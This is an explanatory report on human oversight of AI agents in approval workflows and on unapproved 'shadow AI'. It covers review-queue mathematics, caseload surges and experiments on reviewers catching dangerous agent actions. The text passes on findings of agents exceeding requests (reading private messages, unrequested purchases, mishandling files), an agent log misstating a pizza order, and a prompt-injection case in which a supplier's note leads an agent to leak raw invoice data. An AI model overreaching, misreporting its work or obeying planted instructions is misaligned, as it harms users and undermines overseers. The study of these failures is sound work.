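# Human review of AI agents in administrative approvals, and the use of AI outside central control

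## What are approval workflows, AI agents and shadow AI?

An approval workflow is a fixed series of steps in which an organisation prepares and checks a request, and someone with the authority to decide allows or refuses it. Organisations commonly use these workflows for purchases, access to computer systems, insurance claims, building permits and corrections to official records. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, with some help from forms and simple software rules. Organisations now also give some of the steps to AI agents. An AI agent uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to plan a task, act through other software, observe the result and repeat. Organisations have authorised some of these agents. Employees use others without asking for permission, and AI used this way is called shadow AI.

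### One purchase, from request to record

Suppose the manager of a branch library wants six laptops for public use, at $1,200 each. She fills in a request with the model, the supplier, the total of $7,200, the budget line and a sentence on why the branch needs them. A purchasing officer checks the request against the supplier's quotation and the money left in the budget, and looks for a city contract that would make the laptops cheaper. The request goes to the head of the library service, who may approve purchases of up to $10,000. He can approve it, refuse it or send it back with a question. If he approves it, accounts staff place the order and store the file with its names, dates and documents.

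The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains the reasoning behind such steps in its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, revised in 2025. Federal executive branch agencies must follow these standards. State and local governments and nonprofit organisations may also adopt them, according to GAO's overview page, *The Green Book*.

Errors are caught mainly during the check. If the manager types $12,000 instead of $1,200, the quotation shows the mistake. The decision step is for judging whether this branch should get laptops at all when another has a leaking roof, which no quotation can settle.

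Dividing the work among several people guards against fraud. Separation of duties is the rule that whoever makes a request may not also approve it. GAO goes further and would have different people authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the goods. A manager who could approve her own request might order eight laptops and take two home, and if she also kept the records, the theft would be hard to discover. But two employees can still collude, and a small office may have too few staff to divide the work, in which case GAO expects managers to design some other control.

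Responsibility depends on both the decision and the record. The head of service acts under delegated authority, which means he may decide for the organisation within limits on the amount, type of case or system. The organisation can set those limits through a signature rule or login permissions, and it may require several levels of approval for riskier transactions. An auditor can later use the stored file to establish who allowed the purchase and on what evidence.

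GAO also distinguishes preventive controls from detective controls. Preventive controls, such as the head of service's approval, act before something goes wrong, while detective controls, such as an audit of last quarter's orders, find and correct problems afterwards. GAO tells managers to consider prevention first, since it is generally the most efficient use of resources, and to speed up detection where prevention is not feasible. Much of the argument about AI agents is about which controls can safely move from before the purchase to after it.

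### What an agent is, and where it can stand in the chain

There is no consensus on how to define an AI agent, as IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government commissioned, offers a usable test: a system is an agent only if it runs in a loop, planning how to make progress, acting with the tools available, observing what happened, and repeating. The language model does the planning. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it.

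In the library, an agent responsible for maintaining public equipment might read the inventory, find six laptops past their replacement date, open the supplier's catalogue, find that the usual model is out of stock, compare two others and fill in the request form. Older workflow software would probably have stopped at the missing model, because nobody had written a rule for it. People use agents because they can carry on without such a rule, but for the same reason nobody can list in advance everything an agent will try.

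IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it may choose its own steps. An agent that can place orders has a larger action-space than one that can only read the library's budget, even if the first follows a detailed procedure and the second plans freely.

An agent can take any of several positions in the chain:

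- It can make the request, as above.
- It can prepare the file, gathering the quotation, the budget figure and the inventory record for a human reader.
- It can sort incoming requests, marking the laptops as routine or urgent and choosing whose desk they go to.
- It can recommend approval or refusal.
- It can decide, within whatever delegated authority the organisation has given it.

These positions do not rank neatly by influence. The University of Kent blog post *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical system for student support enquiries that reads a message, assigns a category and a priority, drafts a reply and suggests which service should handle it. A member of staff then sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer it. The human formally decides, but by then the system has already interpreted the case and presented one course as the default. The same could happen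 with the laptops. If an agent prepares the file and leaves out the cheaper city contract, the head of service may approve a poor purchase for reasons that look sound.

### In the loop, on the loop, or nobody watching

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. The agent prepares the laptop order, and nothing goes to the supplier until the head of service approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. The agent places the order, and a purchasing officer who sees it on a screen of outgoing orders can cancel it until the laptops ship. In fully automatic handling, the order goes out with nobody watching, though an auditor may find it months later.

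Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. In the first, the branch goes without laptops while the head of service is on holiday. In the second, the purchase goes ahead even if the purchasing officer is away. An inattentive watcher therefore leaves the organisation unprotected, and there is no delay to draw anyone's notice.

Usage of the terms is not uniform. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a text on trustworthy AI, describes human-in-the-loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision, which is looser than a duty to approve each one. IMDA avoids the phrases in its own scale and describes four levels of involvement:

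| IMDA's level | What it would mean for the library's orders |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | A person approves every action, including each step on the way to the order |
| Agent and human collaborate | The agent works alone between significant steps, but needs approval before any payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, need approval |
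| Agent operates, human observes | No order needs approval; staff may audit orders afterwards |

A person is in the loop at the top three levels, but for fewer of the agent's actions at each level down. The bottom level covers two very different safeguards: a person watching with a cancel button, and an audit long after delivery. An organisation can also mix levels, for example by letting small catalogue orders through and stopping everything above $500. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, so any large organisation will probably use a mixture.

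Fully automatic approval is older than AI agents. For example, a purchasing system can use a fixed rule to approve orders for printer paper under $100. GAO regards automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less open to human error. That judgement fits a fixed rule, which anyone can read beforehand and which always gives the same answer to the same order. It applies less well to language models, whose known weaknesses, according to Reid and colleagues, include fabricated answers and sensitivity to small changes in wording. Two requests for the same laptops might therefore be treated differently if they are phrased differently.

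As the University of Kent post observes, we learn very little from the phrase "human in the loop" about what that person can see, decide or change. The head of service may have the quotation, the budget and ten minutes to review them, or only a one-line summary and forty other files to get through.

### Permission to act and permission to use a tool

The approvals described so far are action approvals, which give permission for one particular act, such as the order for six laptops. Before the library can properly use an agent for purchasing, somebody has to grant tool approval, which is permission for a team to use a given AI tool or agent. That decision usually belongs to a central office, meaning the IT, security, legal or AI governance body that decides which AI tools people may use. IMDA makes a similar distinction between a "green light" for deployment and later checkpoints at which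 a person approves the agent's proposed actions. *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), by KPMG, a consultancy that sells services in this area, advises firms to set up a board from several departments to evaluate, approve and monitor AI tools.

Permission to use an AI tool does not imply approval of a purchase, or the reverse. An approved purchasing agent may still propose an order that the head of service should refuse. He may also correctly approve the laptops without knowing that the manager pasted three suppliers' confidential quotations into an unapproved chatbot to write her justification.

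Both kinds of request have to wait for a limited number of reviewers. Reviewer capacity is the number of requests that reviewers can examine properly in a given time. A purchasing officer who needs ten minutes per file and has six hours a day for the work can examine 36 files a day. If 45 arrive every day, the backlog grows by nine a day. The central office's capacity is also limited. It receives fewer requests, but each may need a security specialist to examine where the data goes, a lawyer to read the supplier's terms, and someone to establish what the tool can access in the organisation's systems.

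The queues also lengthen each other. The central office approves a purchasing agent once, but the agent may then produce hundreds of orders that each need a signature. Reviewers with that many orders may start approving them without examining them, which is known as rubber-stamping. A team waiting for a tool to be approved can also avoid the wait by using it without asking.

### Shadow IT and shadow AI

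People used technology outside central control long before AI tools existed. In late 1981 employees at Bank of America began to buy personal computers for their offices. The data-processing budget did not cover these machines, so employees claimed them as office supplies. The purchasing department noticed only in the summer of 1982, when it found unusually large bills from one chain of computer shops. The bank then created a budget for small computers and chose a standard model.

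The name for this practice came later. *Shadow IT* (Raković, Sakal and colleagues, 2020), a review of 77 papers, traces the research terms to the beginning of this century, when "shadow IT" and "feral systems" appeared, alongside variants such as grey IT and rogue IT. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) found only one to four relevant publications a year from 2003 to 2009, but at least ten in each full year from 2012.

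*Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017) defines shadow IT as hardware, software or services that people build, introduce or use for their job without the organisation's explicit approval or even knowledge. Its example is an employee who puts a file on Dropbox instead of applying for an official remote connection. An unapproved spreadsheet macro also counts, but a personal phone that the employer allows for work does not.

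Scholars disagree about whether shadow IT has to be secret. Klotz and colleagues use "shadow IT" only for covert systems, and "business-managed IT" for systems that a department runs openly in agreement with the IT organisation. Haag and Eckhardt say shadow IT can also be overt, as when IT managers know about a tool but decide that enforcing the official one is not worth the trouble. The broader definition is more helpful for AI, because a tool that everyone in the office knows about may still not have been examined.

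Shadow AI is AI that people use for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. Most of it so far seems to be people typing into chatbots. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Participants at all but one described unsanctioned use as common, but the researchers found no evidence of unsanctioned agents. Senior staff may not see everything employees do on their laptops, so they could have missed some agents.

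A shadow agent is shadow AI that can act in the organisation's systems as well as produce text. Canale and Soulis (2026) stress in *Detecting Shadow AI* that agents on an employee's computer act with that employee's privileges. If the library manager ran one while logged in to the purchasing system, it could submit orders that would be recorded as hers. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 software developers' machines, in which about half had at least one connector that gives agents access to tools, some of them outside the central inventory. Because the survey covered developers, it is weak evidence about libraries or water companies.

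The same gap affects the study of action approval. Most measurements of people approving agents' proposed actions come from software development, where agents first came into everyday use. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, which classed 67% of them as software development tools. Reid and colleagues regard programming as something of an exception among uses of agents, because a computer can test the output and errors surface quickly. A programmer who wrongly approves a code change may see a test fail within minutes, but the head of the library service has no such test to show that the branch needed four laptops rather than six. Findings about programmers may therefore apply to purchasing staff when they concern the number of requests, but may not when they depend on how easily a reviewer can spot a mistake.

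## Can human reviewers keep pace as requests multiply?

Human reviewers can keep pace only while they have more time than it takes to examine the requests they receive. Waits become long well before a team reaches that limit. AI agents push teams toward it because an agent can write in seconds a request that would take an employee half an hour. AI can also shorten each review, and much of the disagreement is about which effect is larger.

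### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose the city puts five purchasing officers like the library's, each with 360 working minutes a day and ten minutes a file, in one team with a shared queue. Together they have 1,800 minutes a day, enough for 180 requests. Utilisation is the share of that time that the arriving work takes up:

utilisation = (requests per day × minutes per request) ÷ (reviewers × minutes per reviewer per day)

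At 120 requests a day, utilisation is 1,200 ÷ 1,800, or 67%. At 170 it is 94%, so the team still has time to spare on average, but requests wait because they arrive unevenly. Eight may come in five minutes after a quarter of an hour with none, and the reviewers cannot save that idle time for the rush. A team needs plenty of spare time to clear one rush before the next begins.

The Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out for telephone exchanges, gives the average wait before a review begins:

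mean wait = P × m ÷ (c × (1 − u))

Here c is the number of reviewers, m the average minutes per review, u the utilisation, and P the chance that a new request finds every reviewer busy. To find P, let a = c × u. Then:

P = T ÷ (S + T), where T = (a^c ÷ c!) ÷ (1 − u) and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

At 120 requests a day, a is 3.33 and P is 0.33, which gives a mean wait of about two minutes. The wait climbs steeply as requests increase because the formula divides by 1 − u, the spare share of the team's time. That share falls from a third at 120 requests a day to a ninetieth at 178.

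| Requests a day | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 67% | 33% | 2 minutes |
| 150 | 83% | 62% | 7 minutes |
| 170 | 94% | 86% | 31 minutes |
| 175 | 97% | 93% | 67 minutes |
| 178 | 99% | 97% | 175 minutes |
| 200 | 111% | all | no stable average: the backlog grows by 20 a day |

Increasing requests from 120 to 170 a day adds 29 minutes to the wait, and another eight requests a day add 144 minutes. A manager who matches staff to average demand, with capacity to review 180 requests a day and 178 arriving, therefore creates a wait of nearly three hours.

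These figures assume that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely around an average of ten minutes (an exponential distribution), that requests go in order of arrival to whichever reviewer is free, and that nobody gives up waiting. They count only working minutes, and unfinished requests carry over to the next morning. Waits near the limit would be about half as long if every review took exactly ten minutes, but waits would be longer if agents submitted their requests in batches. The figures are also long-run averages. At 178 requests a day, the queue would take months to settle, so a manager could watch it for two weeks and see nothing wrong.

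Above 180 requests a day, the formula no longer applies, and the backlog grows each day by the number of requests over 180. At 200 a day, the backlog reaches 400 after 20 working days. Because the team completes 180 requests a day, a new request then waits more than two days. After a year of 250 working days, the backlog is 5,000 and the delay is about 28 working days. At 600 requests a day, reviewers would have three minutes for each request if they were to keep up.

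### What gives way in an overloaded queue

If the reviewers keep spending ten minutes on each request, approvals will be delayed. The library will get its laptops late, and the supplier's quotation may expire in the meantime. But everyone can see the delay, and the people waiting will complain.

Less thorough review is harder to notice than a backlog. If 200 requests arrive each day, reviewers who cut their time per request from ten minutes to eight can handle 225 and clear the backlog. Nobody has to authorise this, and a chart of waiting times would show an improvement even though reviewers were missing mistakes they used to catch.

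An organisation can hire more reviewers. At 200 requests a day, a sixth reviewer brings the mean wait down to about 18 minutes, which is a good return on one salary. At 600 a day, the team would need at least 17 people, and few managers will treble a department to handle the extra requests that come from software getting better at filling in forms.

Escalating fewer requests shortens the queue, just as adding staff does. If a rule approves 40 of the 200 requests without human review, the five reviewers handle the remaining 160 and the mean wait falls to about 13 minutes. Whether this is safe depends entirely on which requests skip review.

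People can also bypass the queue. A manager might split one order into two that each fall below the approval limit, or a team might act without approval and explain later. This too shortens the measured queue, so a fall in requests after long delays is not necessarily an improvement.

### Evidence that requests are rising

The best figures come from public bodies, because they publish their caseloads. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched 12 countries for services where requests had become more numerous or more complex. They included a case only if an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. From 2,288 candidate services, they kept 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials themselves made the attribution in 58 of these cases.

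Some German social courts, for example, blame AI-generated claims for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Requests are also getting longer, and some submissions to these courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues classed 60% of their cases as involving more requests and 90% as involving more complex ones, with many involving both. In the five-reviewer example, the ten minutes needed for each request may therefore increase along with the number of requests.

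In almost all the cases, a language model wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand. Agents that fill in and send forms by themselves hardly appear in the data. They may still be rare, or they may be hard to spot, since a short form completed by an agent looks like any other. Making requests easier also raised demand before AI. Schmitz and colleagues cite an app for requesting city services in Boston that increased reports by 33%.

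They caution that their method cannot show that AI caused any of the surges, and some of the volumes began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. British employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers, show how hard it is to isolate the cause. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reported that judges had warned that AI was adding to the volume and complexity of submissions. By the summer the backlog of single claims had reached a record 70,000. City AM's reporter Harris-Davison (2026), in *Workers' rights overhaul pushes Employment Tribunal to breaking point*, linked the same record to new employment laws. Young (2026), in *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*, gave figures that point to a further cause. New claims rose by 28%, but the number that tribunals closed fell by 6%, so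 a backlog would have grown even if new claims had stayed flat.

A surge in judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, is more surprising because bringing a claim takes money and effort. Guy and Tomlinson (2026) report in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* that claimants in England and Wales made 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025. The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims. Guy and Tomlinson treat this as a theory to test and note that the rise is less striking when compared with the caseloads of the mid-2010s.

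Australia's Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal for workplace disputes, has gone further in blaming AI. It received 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous year, according to its *General Manager statement* (2026). The statement puts the likely growth in total workload at over 70% in three years and calls the situation "unsustainable". The Commission's president, Adam Hatcher, said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI is the principal cause, as quoted in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. His evidence includes telltale AI phrasing in many applications. This phrasing shows that applicants use AI, but not how many would have applied without it. The general manager's statement also mentions budget constraints, several very large cases and a long shift from collective disputes to individual ones.

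The Commission coped for a while. In the year to June 2025 it closed just over 43,000 matters, half of them within five weeks and 90% within twelve, according to Australian Mining Review's *AREEA calls for FWC reform amid surge in workplace claims*. It had received about 44,000, so it was very close to the point where a backlog starts to grow. To help it keep up, the Commission is developing an AI tool that checks workplace agreements for missing or doubtful terms before a member decides on them. According to Rose (2026), in *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload*, a bill introduced in June 2026 would also let the Commission decide some matters on written documents alone and restrict people who repeatedly bring baseless claims.

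Some critics think cases are also being examined less thoroughly than before. HRD's *Surging Fair Work claims leave employers at a disadvantage* quotes an article in which a former vice president of the Commission and a law firm partner, arguing on behalf of employers, wrote that conciliators, short of time, increasingly discourage discussion of whether a dismissal was justified. The Commission, however, says it steers its conferences towards settlement because it has no power to decide these disputes at that stage. It can be hard for outsiders to tell a sensible focus on settlement from a loss of scrutiny.

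All these figures concern requests from the public, so they are weaker evidence about purchase orders or access requests inside an organisation, where employees have fewer reasons to send thousands of speculative applications. Schmitz and colleagues also judge the damage to governments so far to be moderate.

### When approval becomes a formality

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that a permanent overload turns review into a formality. He reasons that if the number of items multiplied by the time each needs for proper review exceeds the reviewers' time, some items get no review or all of them get less. He cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours allotted to each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, which were on average less likely to be valid.

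An organisation may not notice that its reviewers are overloaded, because it learns only about the errors they catch. Suppose that 5% of requests contain a serious error. At 180 requests a day there are nine errors, and reviewers who catch two thirds of them find six and miss three. At 600 requests a day there are 30 errors, and if hurried reviewers catch only one third, they find ten and miss 20. The detection rates are invented, but in this example the team reports more caught errors than before while almost seven times as many get through.

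Naito names three conditions under which the overload persists. First, a person or organisation remains accountable for mistakes and so cannot leave the review to software. Second, review capacity grows slowly. Third, anyone may submit requests, so their number is not limited to what reviewers can handle.

AI could speed up reviewers as well as applicants, because much of a purchasing officer's ten minutes goes on finding the quotation, the budget line and any existing city contract. Suppose the search takes six minutes and the judgement four, and an agent takes over the search completely. The five reviewers can then handle 450 requests a day. That is enough if 200 requests arrive each day. At 600 they still can't keep up, and they now also depend on what the agent put in the file.

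Naito's answer is that a single improvement only buys time if requests keep growing by a constant percentage. With fixed staff, the number of years before overload is:

t = ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Here s is capacity divided by the present load, and g is the yearly growth in load. With 170 requests a day, capacity for 180 and growth of 30% a year, the team is overloaded in under three months. If AI halves the time per review, the team can keep up for about 2.9 years. Even permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones the overload by only 11.4 years at that growth rate. Slowing the growth helps more, and if growth stops, the overload may never come.

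AI assistance could keep improving, however, and by Naito's mathematics, reviewers can keep up indefinitely if their capacity grows by the same percentage as the load. Models are improving quickly, so this might happen for some years. But if capacity has to rise by 30% a year through faster reviews alone, a ten-minute review shrinks to less than three minutes after five years and about 44 seconds after ten. The queue keeps moving, but at some point in those years the reviewer stops examining requests and merely releases them. AI can shorten the preparation almost without limit, but it can shorten the judgement only by taking over part of it, which means the organisation has changed who decides.

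The assumption of steady compound growth is the weaker part of Naito's argument. He describes his inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and his projections rest on assumed ranges. A city will not buy 30% more laptops every year for ten years, whatever its agents propose, because it would run out of money. Naito also limits the argument to places where anyone may submit, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. He excludes a fixed medical staff using AI for diagnosis, because the institution controls the caseload and better tools may be enough. Most internal approvals are closer to the medical case, because an organisation can slow its agents down if they send reviewers too many requests.

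### A human in the loop as an "untenable" demand

Some officials think agencies no longer have the staff for proper review. At a technology conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called the common advice to always keep a human in the loop "untenable" for government (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). After staff and contract cuts, he wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to people.

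Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges and a minimal role. He would let them run without a person only where an agency had a sound framework for managing risk, had analysed its networks, and had a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal systems and outside networks. The agency would also monitor its networks and tools continuously, on the "zero trust" principle that no user or program gets access merely because it is already inside.

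Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event. He favoured keeping humans in the loop and said AI poses a real threat to security. He compared deploying it to giving a child a gun, in that whoever hands it over is responsible for what happens.

Rojas was talking about what his department can staff, and Phogat about who must answer for the result. Holding an official accountable does not add reviewers, and an official with 600 files a day is accountable for decisions that he has not really made. Rojas's safeguards restrict which systems and resources an agent can access. That is good protection against an intruder or an agent that strays outside its task, but it does little about a bad decision within the task. An agent with permission to pay one supplier from one budget can still pay for six laptops when the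 branch needed four, and a network monitor will not detect the mistake. If an agency has no reviewers for this kind of work, it needs another check on the decision itself, such as a spending limit or an audit soon afterwards.

### Setting a limit on each reviewer's load

In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute propose that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer before a backlog forms. Each level of risk would have its own limit, set for a stated period. For the purchasing team, this might mean at most eight large contracts a day at 20 minutes each and 16 routine orders at ten minutes each. That would take 320 of a reviewer's 360 minutes, or 89%, and leave some room for a rush.

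The organisation then tracks several measures together:

- the age of the requests in the queue
- approvals per hour
- how long reviewers spend on each request
- how often software escalates a request to a person
- how often reviewers overrule what the system proposed
- how many deliberately planted errors they catch

No single measure is enough. A team that has gone from ten minutes per request to three will have a short queue and a high number of approvals per hour. The change would show up only in the time per request and in how many planted errors the team catches.

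When the load exceeds the limit, Reid and colleagues require the system to slow down, pause low-priority agents, or bring in more reviewers, rather than ask the existing reviewers to hurry. The rule matters most where a human is only on the loop, because the software then has to hold back an agent's actions by itself, and somebody must decide in advance which agents count as low priority.

The framework does not specify how high the limit should be. Naito suggests that an organisation use its own records to plot daily workload against wrong approvals, missed defects and later reversals for each type of task, then set the limit safely below the point where errors begin to rise. Planted errors would then show whether the limit still holds. The method needs a reliable record of which past approvals were wrong. Appeals give courts such a record, but a purchasing department may have to re-examine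 a sample of old orders with more time than the original reviewers had.

A limit protects the reviewers' attention but does not shorten the queue. If the five officers stop at 160 requests a day while 200 arrive, the backlog grows by 40 a day, twice as fast as before. So somebody must also reduce the number of requests. Inside an organisation, this can be as simple as giving each agent a daily allowance of requests or making it combine twenty small orders into one.

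Public bodies have less freedom. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had made applying harder in 17% of the cases they studied, for instance by restricting access. Such measures are quick and usually work, but they deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Naito would make heavy users wait longer and tie the wait to a verified person, so that the rich cannot pay to avoid it, though he accepts that this raises ethical problems of its own. In 2007 the US patent office issued a rule capping the number of claims an applicant could include in a patent application as of right. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office withdrew it two years later.

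## How often do reviewers catch a bad request?

In three experiments published in 2026, reviewers refused between 14% and 76% of bad requests. The rate was lowest in a test with one dangerous request among many routine ones, and highest in a test where half the requests were bad and the screen explained what each would do. A purchasing officer's work is closer to the 14% test, since most orders are fine and nothing on the form identifies the few that are not.

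### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, a programming agent sold by the AI developer Anthropic, used to ask its user to approve each action by default. In August 2026 the company began moving individual and team subscribers to "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the main experiment behind that decision.

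The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed.

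The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

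On these figures, adding human review to the automated check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, so the testers were not noticing a kind of danger that the software misses. About one command in ten got past both.

Testers were also less likely to catch a dangerous command later in a session. They refused about 17% of these commands early on, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. The difference looks like fatigue, but testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would help to rule this out, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so.

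The experiment has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions for its users. The setting was artificial, and the testers had no stake in the code, so they may have read the prompts less carefully than someone who would lose a week's work. Anthropic also gives no figure for how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command.

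The company's records of real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

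### A test with people outside software

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

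The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each action. Their job was easier than that of Anthropic's testers because more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, the prompts described them in plain language, and the session took about 11 minutes.

Refusal rates also varied with the action. Only 12% of participants refused to let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked for the call, while 79% refused to let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts both as overreach, so some of the "missed" cases may be people accepting help they liked. Accepting such help is different from approving a command that destroys files, which partly explains why detection rates from different experiments are hard to compare.

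### Approval rates and rejected plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone does not prove it, because it depends on how many requests deserve refusal:

approval rate = 1 − [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the share of requests that are bad, d is the share of bad requests that reviewers refuse, and f is the share of good requests that they refuse by mistake. Suppose that two offices each receive 1,000 requests and refuse 30, so both have an approval rate of 97%. In the first office, 30 requests are bad and the reviewers catch them all. In the second, 200 are bad and the reviewers miss 170 of them.

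Users' settings are better evidence that people are tired of the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts switched off, and about 62% of users have switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for operating system commands at least once. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files, links this habit to damage. User review failed in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

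Claude Code users respond quite differently to plans, which outline the work the agent proposes to do, and reject 39% of them. A plan arrives before the work begins, is written in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has a view about, whereas a single command comes in the middle of the work, may be hard to read, and usually turns out to be harmless. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate is evidence that they engage with plans, but not that they find the errors in them.

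The contrast is still a reason to ask people fewer, larger questions. The head of the library service could approve one plan to replace six public laptops, with a named model, a named supplier and a limit of $7,200, instead of approving the catalogue search, the comparison of models, the form and the order separately. He would also be deciding whether the branch needs the laptops, which is the question he is best placed to judge.

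Asking people to review fewer actions may not be enough to help them catch more overreach. In another of Yan's groups, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The 44 people in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the group that had to review all 18 actions.

A plan also covers only what the agent intends to do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who does not know how the agent made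 the file. To catch this, a reviewer who approved a sensible plan at the start would need to see that the agent later departed from it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People miss rare things more often than common ones. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of the objects they had to find when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

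The reason seems to be that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which searchers answered "nothing there" faster and looked at fewer objects when targets were rare. They also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests they had become less willing to report a target, not simply less able to recognise one. An officer who has seen 200 sound quotations in a row has the same reason to stop at the first page, although reading a purchase file is different from scanning an X-ray image.

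Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study of agents were bad, so its detection rates are probably too optimistic for an office where nearly every request is fine. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, the share of real targets is well below 1%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). But motivation can reduce the tendency to miss rare targets, according to the title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback*, so staff who care about the outcome may do better than paid testers.

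People also defer to a machine's account of its own work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related tendency, anchoring, leads people to agree with a recommendation they saw before forming their own view. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 employees of a large technology company using an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked it to order a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, although the basket visible in the browser held only two.

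A harder task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even with a person supervising. In later sessions, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The samples are small, but they show how people can accept a plausible description of the steps instead of checking the result.

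Reviewers' attention declines with repetition. The largest piece of evidence for this in work with agents is the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, although it is unclear who was still clicking after 50 prompts. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a much smaller study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models such fatigue in a simulation, which cannot establish how quickly real reviewers tire.

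Skill can also fade with disuse. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and is least prepared for the rare times it fails. A purchasing officer who no longer compares suppliers herself will gradually know less about what a laptop should cost.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

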